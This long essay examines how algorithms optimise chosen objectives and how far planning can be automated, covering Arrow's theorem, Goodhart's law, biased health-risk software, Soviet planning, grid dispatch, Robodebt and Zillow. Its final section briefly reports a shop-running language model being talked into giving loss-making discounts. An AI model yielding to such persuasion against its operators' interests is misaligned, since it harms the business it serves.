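Optimising means finding the actions that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. Somebody must first choose that quantity, which computer scientists call the objective, and so decide which outcomes are better. The workshop with 80 boards and 100 hours of labour made 20 tables and 60 chairs because its owner valued a table at 40 and a chair at 30. If a chair were worth 45, the same calculation would give 80 chairs and no tables.

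One algorithm can set objectives for another. For example, a delivery company's profit target can determine how many minutes a driver gets for each stop, but someone or something also had to set that target.

### Efficient means and worthwhile ends

Weber separated calculation from its purpose in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), a posthumous translation of part of his main work. The reference entry *formal rationality* defines his two terms. The formal rationality of an economy is the extent to which people can and do use numerical calculation to provide for their needs. Money is the best tool for this calculation. The economy's substantive rationality is how well it provides for people according to some ultimate value, such as equality or social justice.

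Suppose a mill can sell a tonne of grain to a distillery for 300 or to a poor village for 200. Selling to the distillery is formally rational, but someone who thinks that everybody should eat before anybody drinks whisky will still consider it a bad use of grain. Better accounting would not end the disagreement, because both sides accept the figures.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber thought formal rationality could increase freedom, since people can pursue their aims more easily when they can predict what courts and officials will do. But he also feared that it would reduce people to cogs in a machine. He saw no neutral standard for choosing between ultimate values, so for him politics was a choice between "warring Gods", as Turner and Factor (1998) put it in *Weber, Max (1864–1920)*.

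Many philosophers, unlike Weber, think that argument can show some ends to be better than others. Even if they are right, a planner would still need a way to find out which ends are better and to convince people who hold other values, and no calculation currently does either.

### Deciding, choosing and judging

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that could imitate a psychotherapist, and was disturbed when users thought it was intelligent. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that people can program, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of things like emotions.

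Weizenbaum based his limits on the use of computers on what people ought to do, not on a limit to machine intelligence. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy read his book as claiming a limit to machine intelligence, Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain. He argued that this intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because it would not come from a human life. Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) reports Weizenbaum's conclusion that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in courts or psychiatry, but always on grounds that people should refuse to accept.

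McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine practising psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting into the brain also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that the harm a cure does matters too. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He offered this as a belief, but it is partly a prediction about patients, which researchers can test.

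Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as being about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do. Reserving tasks for humans can favour a lazy or prejudiced human judge over a machine that makes far fewer mistakes. Weizenbaum's argument is strongest where the reasons for a decision matter as well as the result. For example, a prisoner is entitled to know why a parole board refused release, even if the board was right.

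The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction, between reckoning and judgement, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he defines reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel. He defines judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith expected AI to produce world-changing reckoning systems, but saw nothing in the field that came close to judgement.

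The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, thinks this is still true. She counts winning medals in mathematics competitions, writing computer code and conversing fluently as reckoning. She also shares Smith's fears that people will rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgement, and that they will be so impressed by it that they come to expect only reckoning from one another.

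Smith's definition makes his claim hard to test because it requires a system to care about the difference between right and wrong. A machine could give the same answers as a wise judge without caring about anything. METR found that models do worse on tasks that depend on judgement, but this finding concerns the quality of their work, which may improve. A machine that doesn't care is good enough for a patient who only wants the correct diagnosis, but good answers may not be enough for a defendant who wants a judge who understands what a prison sentence means.

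### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgement" more narrowly, to mean working out how good or bad each result of an action would be. They argue that as AI makes prediction cheaper, judgement becomes more valuable, much as cheaper coffee raises the demand for sugar.

A bank that checks card payments for fraud shows why. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, F the loss from approving a fraud and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving costs pF on average and refusing costs (1 − p)C, so the bank should refuse the payment when

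p > C/(C + F)

Suppose a bank loses 200 when it approves a fraudulent payment and 10 when it refuses a genuine one. It should refuse payments with a fraud risk above about 4.8%. If it loses 50 for each genuine payment refused, because embarrassed customers move to another bank, it should refuse only those above 20%. With a crude model that gives every payment a risk of 1%, the bank approves them all in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which loss is correct. If a better model identifies payments with a risk of 10%, the bank should refuse them if the loss is 10 and approve them if it is 50, and a fraud model doesn't estimate that loss.

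The same economists found in a 2019 paper that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgement and lowers the returns to others. A machine can also learn to predict people's judgements from enough examples. AI therefore tends to make human judgement more valuable but does not always do so, and the effect may not last for routine decisions.

The bank also has an easier task than a government, since it can express everything as a gain or loss to itself. In a society, the same decision brings different gains and losses to different people.

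### Why preferences do not simply add up

An obvious goal for a planner is to give people what they want. Suppose three residents rank the projects their town could build:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | School | Park |
| Ben | School | Park | Clinic |
| Carla | Park | Clinic | School |

Ana and Carla prefer the clinic to the school, so the clinic wins that vote by two to one. The school beats the park and the park beats the clinic by the same margin. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each resident's own ranking is consistent. If the town votes on two projects first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the project.

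The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning the rankings of a finite number of people into one collective ranking of three or more options, and asked for five things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
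- If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. An algorithm is also a rule, so a faster computer does not help. His theorem applies equally to parliaments and committees, so it gives no reason to prefer them to a planner.

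One way around it is to give up a condition. Suppose each person's ranking gives two points to the first option, one to the second and none to the third. Three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B wins with seven points, against six for A and two for C. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This breaks the fourth condition, but many people would accept that to get a clear result.

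Another way is to require the rule to work for only some rankings. If the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people produces no cycles. Disputes about a single budget often have roughly this form, but disputes that mix money, religion and the environment usually do not.

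A planner can also ask how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out. Suppose the residents score the projects out of ten:

| | Clinic | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 12 |

The school now wins. But adding the scores assumes that a point means the same for everyone. If each of Carla's points stands for a feeling twice as strong as the others', her scores should count double. The totals then become 26, 19 and 22, and the clinic wins. Carla prefers the clinic to the school, and she can also get the clinic by claiming that it is worth 10 to her. Comparing strengths of preference is the most promising approach, because people do it every day when they give up a seat to someone who needs it more. But someone still has to decide how much each person's needs count, because the scores don't include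 that.

### Problems that nobody can state neutrally

People may also disagree about what the problem is. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or winning a chess game, with "wicked" ones, such as crime or poverty. A tame problem has a clear statement and a test for whether someone has solved it.

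People disagree about what causes street crime. One person attributes it to too few police, another to too many guns and a third to a lack of jobs, and each explanation implies a different remedy. A planner who asks an algorithm for the best distribution of patrols has already assumed that policing is the remedy. Rittel and Webber listed ten features of such "wicked" problems, including that the work has no definite end, that solutions are better or worse instead of true or false, and that every attempt has consequences. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it.

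Critics think the category of wicked problems is too broad. Few problems have all ten features, but almost every political dispute has some, so the label can become an excuse for not trying to solve them. In 2017, John Alford and Brian Head proposed sorting problems by how complex they are and how much the people involved disagree. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued in 2019 that no sharp line separates wicked problems from tame ones.

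Planning problems fit better on a scale from tame to wicked than in two separate categories. Routing refuse lorries is close to the tame end once a council has agreed which streets matter most, and reducing crime is far from it. Software can help even with reducing crime by working out what follows from each statement of the problem, but the council must still choose which statement to act on.

### When a measure becomes a target

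Once people agree on a goal, they need a way to measure it. Health, learning and safety have no natural unit, so planners use measurable proxies such as survival rates, test scores or reported crimes. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

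Cheating is one cause. English hospitals once had a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait outside in ambulances because the clock started only when they came in. The targets also coincided with large improvements in reported waiting times, so a proxy can do some good even while people game it.

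A proxy can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose a planner estimates the value of many projects, and each estimate is the true value plus an unrelated error. If both follow bell curves, and P is how far a project's estimate lies above the average, the project's expected true value lies above the average by

P × (variance of true values)/(variance of true values + variance of errors)

If true values and errors have equal variances, a project's true value is on average half as far from the mean as its estimate. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking of ten projects then has an estimate about 22 above the mean and a true value about 11 above it. For the best-looking of a thousand, the figures are about 46 and 23. Searching through more projects still finds better ones, but the gap between estimate and true value doubles, so a more powerful optimiser needs a more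 accurate proxy. If a few errors are enormous, the top of the list may consist almost entirely of overestimated projects.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Many hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses extra help from dedicated nurses, and use software to find those who need it most. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used programs, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

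The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile for it. The software did not use race, but at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The developer had chosen to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The software did that well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White ones. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, work and childcare, mistrust and discrimination as possible reasons. Predicted costs therefore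 understated Black patients' need for care relative to that of White patients.

They then trained three new algorithms the same way on the same kinds of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
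| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three looked similar on the usual tests of accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled. In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the last patients admitted from each group were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

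The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The error was in the choice of target, and correcting it required no new statistical method.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts mild and severe illnesses equally, and people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. All the versions assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, though some may not.

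Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that organisations often overlook such problems even when their staff have the necessary facts. A programmer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes them, but see this as a technical detail rather than a privacy issue. If the programmer does raise it, managers may not trust a programmer's view on ethics. Hayek's tin users can respond to a price without knowing its cause, but a company cannot learn from a price that its software is treating someone unfairly. Gogoll's argument is theoretical and does not measure how common the problem is.

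### Human proxies and learned goals

Defenders of algorithms can point out that people chose the bad target. Health insurers, hospitals and government agencies all used cost to predict need. Doctors corrected little of the resulting bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have produced 18.3%, and selecting those with the most predicted illnesses would have produced 26.9%.

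Researchers could find the mistake in the software by comparing its scores with the patients' health, and could fix it by changing one target. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors is much harder. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who took part in the study, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. His argument is convincing where outsiders can get the data, but developers rarely allow that. He is also wary of automation, and Mitchell quotes him as being "far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence".

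A more ambitious reply is that nobody needs to write the goal down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour, which avoids fixing a crude target in advance. But behaviour reflects mistakes and lack of opportunity as well as wishes. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop but be unable to. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of goals and errors, so a machine needs assumptions about how people go wrong. The health software in effect made this kind of inference when it took low spending as a sign of low need.

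Machines could also learn goals from discussion. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported experiments in which groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on divisive questions, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The system predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, then combined the rankings with a voting rule to pick one. Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too, but people may disagree less after a good discussion, which makes cycles less likely.

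Current AI can discuss values with skill. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as slightly more thoughtful and correct than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Such results make it hard to argue that machines can only handle numbers. But these ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers. METR found that even much newer models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

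### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the usual description of future AI as "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recounts asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She thinks the word reduces being human to solving problems efficiently, and so leads people to value their own freedom and responsibility less, a concern close to Smith's second fear.

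Vallor's criticism counts more against the claim that algorithms can calculate everything than against warnings about AI. Bengio could stop using the word "superhuman" and still worry about losing control, because a system that outperforms people at strategy and engineering could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Vallor is more certain than the evidence allows when she writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. But she is right that a higher score on reasoning tests does not make a system's goals better than anyone else's.

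### Competence and authority

By late 2026 the dispute had moved from what machines can do to what people should let them decide. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, a December essay for Time, Marshall (2026) warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Hedges (2026) interviews the historian Jill Lepore, who describes a small Silicon Valley elite that wants to replace liberal democracy with automated systems. Lepore traces the elite's ideas to the early twentieth-century technocracy movement.

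In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) asks who gets a say in how AI is used. She cites Stanford's AI Index, according to which companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. She adds that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. This call is hard to reconcile with Lepore's description, at least as a statement of what the industry says it wants, though publishing a principle doesn't give anyone a vote. Daly wants teachers to have a say over AI in classrooms, and residents over data centres that use their electricity.

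These writers are concerned with authority, the right to make a decision, rather than competence, the ability to make it well. A doctor may know much better than a patient which operation is needed, but has no right to operate on an adult of sound mind who refuses. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone who knows better therefore has the right to be in charge.

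Other philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, think that political power is justified by its results. On that view, a machine that governed much better than people could have a claim to govern. This is the best case for letting a machine choose the goals, but someone would first have to show that it governs better. A machine's diagnoses can be checked against patients' later records, but people disagree about what counts as success in a choice between liberty and equality, so a test of the machine's competence would already favour one side.

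People can delegate how to reach a goal and still choose the goal themselves. The British government sets a target for inflation, and the Bank of England decides which interest rate will meet it. Parliament can change this arrangement, and Bank officials must explain their decisions to it. An algorithm could take over more of the Bank's work on the same terms.

Those terms depend on someone being able to question the result. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 fear that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". In that case, there would be nothing to argue with. Even if a law makes a minister responsible for every decision a machine takes, a minister who cannot follow the reasoning, and has no staff who can, will be answering for choices that nobody in the government made.

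## Algorithmic planning in practice

Governments and companies have planned by calculation for about a century, on scales from a national economy to a vending machine. Their records show which planning tasks cause the most trouble.

### Soviet material balances

The Soviet Union made the longest attempt to plan a whole economy. Its state planning committee, Gosplan, drew up a material balance for each important product, listing expected supplies on one side and planned uses on the other. If factories needed more steel than the mills would produce, the planners raised the mills' target, cut some allocations or arranged imports. Gosplan balanced about 2,000 products this way, and other agencies and ministries balanced many thousands more. Shalizi estimates that the economy had about 12 million products, so most appeared only inside broad categories.

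The calculation was crude. The American economist Herbert Levine, who studied the method in the 1950s, found that planners seldom worked out what was needed to produce the extra inputs, and often told factories to manage with less instead. In the earlier example of energy and manufacturing, a planner who stopped after two rounds would order 72 units of energy and 63.6 of manufactured goods. The economy needs 81.3 and 77.1, and computers could have closed such gaps.

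Computers would have done less to fix bad incentives. Managers earned bonuses for meeting targets, and planners usually based next year's target on this year's output, so managers hid spare capacity. They also hoarded materials in case deliveries failed. The units used in targets could distort production too. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their targets were set in tonnes.

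Soviet central planning could concentrate resources on a few priorities, such as heavy industry and weapons. But by Western estimates, annual growth fell from 5–6% in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s, and the system ended with the Soviet state in 1991. Falling oil revenue and badly sequenced reforms contributed to the collapse, so it does not show the effect of planning alone. The shortages and hoarding are better evidence of that effect, because the Hungarian economist János Kornai also found them in other centrally planned economies.

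### OGAS and Cybersyn

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network for planning, later known as OGAS. He wanted a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. He expected the network to cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and to pay for itself several times over. According to the Cosmos Institute, the idea worried the US government enough for the CIA to create a task force.

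The Soviet leadership refused to fund the full network in 1970. The Cosmos Institute blames the price, which it puts at over a trillion dollars in today's money. Converting the price of 20 billion roubles at the official exchange rate and adjusting for inflation gives closer to $200 billion, although that rate poorly reflected what roubles could buy. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), puts more weight on ministries that fought for control of the project and did not want outsiders to see their data. His explanation fits the fact that the ministries then funded their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

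Chile built a much smaller system called Cybersyn. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help it run the industries it was nationalising. Factories sent a few figures a day, such as output, stocks and absences, by telex to a mainframe computer in Santiago. Software compared each figure with its recent values and flagged unusual changes. The factory then had some time to solve the problem before the alert went to a higher level. According to the historian Eden Medina, about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined to some degree by May 1973. The military coup that September ended the project.

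Cybersyn had one serious trial. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where to send the lorries still running. The episode is evidence that fast communication helps a government in a crisis. The forecasting software and a simple model of the economy never ran long enough for anyone to compare the results with what managers would have achieved without them. Fernández Salguero therefore treats Cybersyn as a feedback system in which people made the decisions, not as proof that anyone can optimise a national economy.

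OGAS was rejected and nobody ever ran it, so neither supporters nor critics of planning can cite it as evidence of whether such a system would have worked. But its rejection shows that, even in a dictatorship, a planner depends on organisations that may refuse to share what they know.

### Electricity dispatch

Some central planning works very well. Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match at every moment, and in much of the United States a grid operator decides which power stations generate. Because a large station may need hours to warm up, the operator chooses which stations to start a day ahead, by solving an integer program. On the day, it recalculates each station's output about every five minutes.

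Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts for an hour. Wind can supply 30 at no extra cost, gas plant A can supply 50 at 40 dollars per megawatt, and gas plant B can supply 50 at 70 dollars per megawatt. The cheapest plan uses all the wind, all of A and 20 megawatts from B, and costs 3,400 dollars. If the line from A can carry only 40 megawatts, B has to supply 30 and the cost rises to 3,700 dollars. One more megawatt of capacity on that line would save 30 dollars, and this saving is called the shadow price of the line's capacity.

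Real operators solve this problem on grids with thousands of lines and many possible breakdowns. MISO, which serves all or part of fifteen American states and Manitoba, dispatches more than a thousand generating units. It estimated that central dispatch and the related markets saved between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion from 2007 to 2010.

An electricity grid operator can manage all of the planner's tasks. Meters collect the data, and forecasts need to reach only minutes or a day ahead. Mistakes show up within seconds as a change in the grid's frequency, and reserve stations respond before most customers notice. The operator can also penalise a station that ignores its instructions.

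However, the 40 and 70 dollars in the example are offers from competing owners, so the operator's calculation relies on market prices rather than replacing them. Owners can also cheat. In California in 2000 and 2001, traders at Enron and other companies exploited the rules and drove up prices, and operators now check offers much more closely. Dispatch also cannot supply power from stations that have broken down. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas disabled power stations and gas supplies, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. The failure resulted from years of decisions about how well to protect equipment against cold, and dispatch software does not make those decisions.

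### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate one but whose blood or tissue type does not match. A kidney exchange collects medical data on such pairs and looks for swaps. Suppose donor A could give to patient B, donor B to patient A or patient C, and donor C to patient A. A swap between pairs A and B would provide kidneys for two patients, while giving from A to B, B to C and C to A would provide them for all three.

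Finding the largest set of kidney swaps is NP-hard when the number of patient-donor pairs in each swap is capped at three or more. Exchanges set a cap because surgeons usually operate on everyone in a swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their relative has received a kidney. In 2007 the computer scientists David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm nevertheless found exact solutions for simulated pools of 10,000 pairs. Exchanges now account for more than a thousand transplants a year in the United States.

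Computing is no longer the main obstacle to kidney exchange. In the early years of one national US programme, about 93% of the matches the algorithm proposed never led to a transplant, often because a later test found a problem or someone fell ill. Hospitals also tend to arrange easy swaps themselves and enter only their difficult pairs. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing this and related problems could raise the number of exchange transplants by 30% to 63%. A factory that exaggerates its need for steel has a similar motive, to benefit itself at the expense of the common pool.

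Kidney exchange and electricity dispatch both have a goal that nearly everyone involved accepts, inputs that instruments can measure, quick feedback, and enforceable rules. People still have to decide, for example, how much priority children should get in kidney exchange, but almost nobody disputes that more transplants are better. Steel production has few of these advantages, because the value of a tonne of steel depends on thousands of other plans.

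### Robodebt

Three well-known failures lacked one or more of these conditions. The table gives their scale.

| Programme | People affected | Money | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | About 433,000 people billed | A$1.76 billion claimed unlawfully, of which A$751 million collected | Royal commission, 2023: "neither fair nor legal" |
| Dutch childcare benefits, mostly 2005–2019 | About 40,000 parents recognised as victims | At least €1.2 billion in basic compensation | Parliamentary committee, 2020: breach of basic principles of the rule of law |
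| Zillow Offers, United States, 2018–2021 | About 2,000 jobs cut | $881 million lost in 2021 | The company's own account: house prices were less predictable than it had expected |

Robodebt was an automated scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The system took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and treated any difference from the reported earnings as a probable debt.

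Suppose the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less half of any earnings above 150. A woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses her job and correctly claims 600 a fortnight for the other half. Her income averages 500 a fortnight over the year, which would reduce her benefit to 425. The system calculates an overpayment of 175 in each of the thirteen fortnights she claimed and bills her for 2,275 dollars that she does not owe.

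The software did this arithmetic correctly, and it used no machine learning. The main fault was legal, because the law required officials to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight. The royal commission found that government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. Managers made this worse by requiring recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, whereas officials had previously used averages as a reason to investigate. The government also chose not to appeal when tribunals ruled against it, which avoided a binding precedent.

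### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

According to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), the Netherlands introduced an algorithm in 2013 to detect welfare fraud, and it wrongly accused 30,000 parents and left some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. The Prime Minister and his cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

This account blames the algorithm too much. The model scored applications for childcare benefit by risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials, who received no explanation of the score. It did not order anyone to repay. Many accusations came from investigations in which officials treated all the customers of a suspect childcare agency as possible frauds. The tax authority also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received 10,000 euros and failed to prove a payment of a few hundred might have to return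 all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019, and the parliamentary committee criticised legislators and judges as well as officials.

However, the algorithm itself used nationality as an indicator of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. Removing that variable would have changed whom officials checked, but a parent who made a small paperwork mistake would still have faced ruin.

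### Zillow's house-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, had long published estimates of house values. In 2018 it began to buy houses itself, planning to repair and resell them within months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, many for less than it had spent. It closed the programme that November, and its chief executive said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

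A buyer whose price estimates are right on average can still lose money when sellers know more. Suppose a company's algorithm values two similar houses at $300,000 each, but one is worth $310,000 and the other, which has a noisy neighbour, is worth $290,000. If the company offers $300,000 for each and both owners know what their houses are worth, only the owner of the worse house accepts. The company loses $10,000, although the algorithm's average error across the two houses is zero.

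Zillow's managers also contributed to its losses. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in 2021 they had raised offers above the algorithm's figures to catch up with a competitor, Opendoor. But the method was also at fault, because Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion the following year, when the housing market turned. Zillow learned of its mistakes only after it had bought thousands of houses, whereas a grid operator can correct a bad forecast five minutes later.

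### What a state simplifies away

The political scientist James C. Scott offered a general explanation for such failures in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). To govern a society, he argued, a state must first make it "legible" by reducing it to maps, registers and standard units. In his best-known example, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which they could easily count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well. Later ones often grew badly, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy but did not appear in the accounts.

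Scott thought simplification became disastrous when officials were very confident in scientific design, the state had the power to impose it, and society was too weak to resist. He contrasted official plans with what he called *metis*, the practical knowledge people gain from experience in a particular place.

Robodebt closely fits the first half of Scott's account. The scheme simplified people's incomes to an annual average, which left out the fortnightly earnings that determined their benefits, and recipients who knew what they had earned had to prove it to an automated system. Australia is a democracy, but welfare recipients had little power to resist, and the scheme ended only after legal aid lawyers took it to court. Scott's account explains less well why officials continued after their own lawyers had warned them. They knew about the problem, and the scheme promised large savings.

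Australia's remedy also counts against a simple reading of Scott. Employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay staff, and the benefits agency uses these figures to help people report their income. The state reduced the problem by collecting more detailed data. Grid operators describe a power station with only a few numbers, but their plans work because those numbers include what the decision depends on.

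### Flaws that recur

Wang and colleagues looked for failures that come from the method itself. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. This definition excludes Robodebt, which applied a fixed rule, and Zillow, which priced houses. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight of them, including systems that score defendants, job applicants and borrowers.

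"Against Predictive Optimization" describes seven recurring flaws in systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A system may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not help if the student is leaving because of a move to another city. The outcome a system predicts is often a poor proxy for what matters, as when health costs are used to measure health needs. Training data can differ from the cases a system later meets, and many outcomes are hard to predict at all. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure for which guessing scores 0.5, but independent researchers measured 0.63 in a 2021 study.

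Algorithms can also be unfair between groups, and some of this unfairness is mathematically unavoidable. Suppose an algorithm labels people in two groups of 100 as "high risk" or "low risk", and in each group 60% of those labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk go on to commit a crime. In the first group, 50 people are labeled high risk, so 60 people commit no crime, 20 of whom had that label. In the second group, 20 people are labeled high risk, so 72 commit no crime, 8 of whom had that label. Each label carries the same chance of crime in both groups, but people who commit no crime are three times as likely to be labeled high risk in the first group as in the second (33% against 11%).

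The remaining flaws are that people game the system and often cannot challenge its decisions. An American proposal would have allocated kidneys from dead donors according to how many years each patient was predicted to live after a transplant. It failed partly because it would have favored patients whose kidneys stopped working when they were young, giving them less reason to look after their kidneys. A proper appeal needs an explanation, correct data and someone to review the case, and Wang and colleagues point out that providing these uses up much of the saving promised by automation. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them.

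The usual alternative to these algorithms is human judgement, which is also noisy, costly and biased. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they compare only algorithms. A judge also faces unpredictable defendants and poor proxies, and the arithmetic of the two groups applies to anyone who sorts people by risk. Their evidence for some of the flaws is also indirect, because it comes from similar systems or their own analysis. The comparison therefore shows that the flaws are common, but not that people would do better.

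Wang and colleagues' demand that developers provide the justification is easier to defend, because a faulty system can make the same mistake everywhere it runs, while one judge's mistakes affect one courtroom. They also suggest two alternatives to human judgment and predictive algorithms, which are simple published rules and lotteries among all applicants who meet a minimum standard. Using a lottery means admitting that nobody can tell which of many good applicants will do best, although it would be a poor way to set bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, returns to the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it.

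### Language models as managers

Since 2025, organisations have also tried giving language models open-ended management tasks. In the United States, a member of the government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used one to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model therefore judged longer contracts without all the facts a planner needs. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation and valued about 1,100 at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. The department said that its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything.

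Businesses provide a clearer test because they keep accounts. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of the model Claude in charge of a small office shop. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff persuaded the model to give discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models and better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks. One of the most helpful changes was forcing the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

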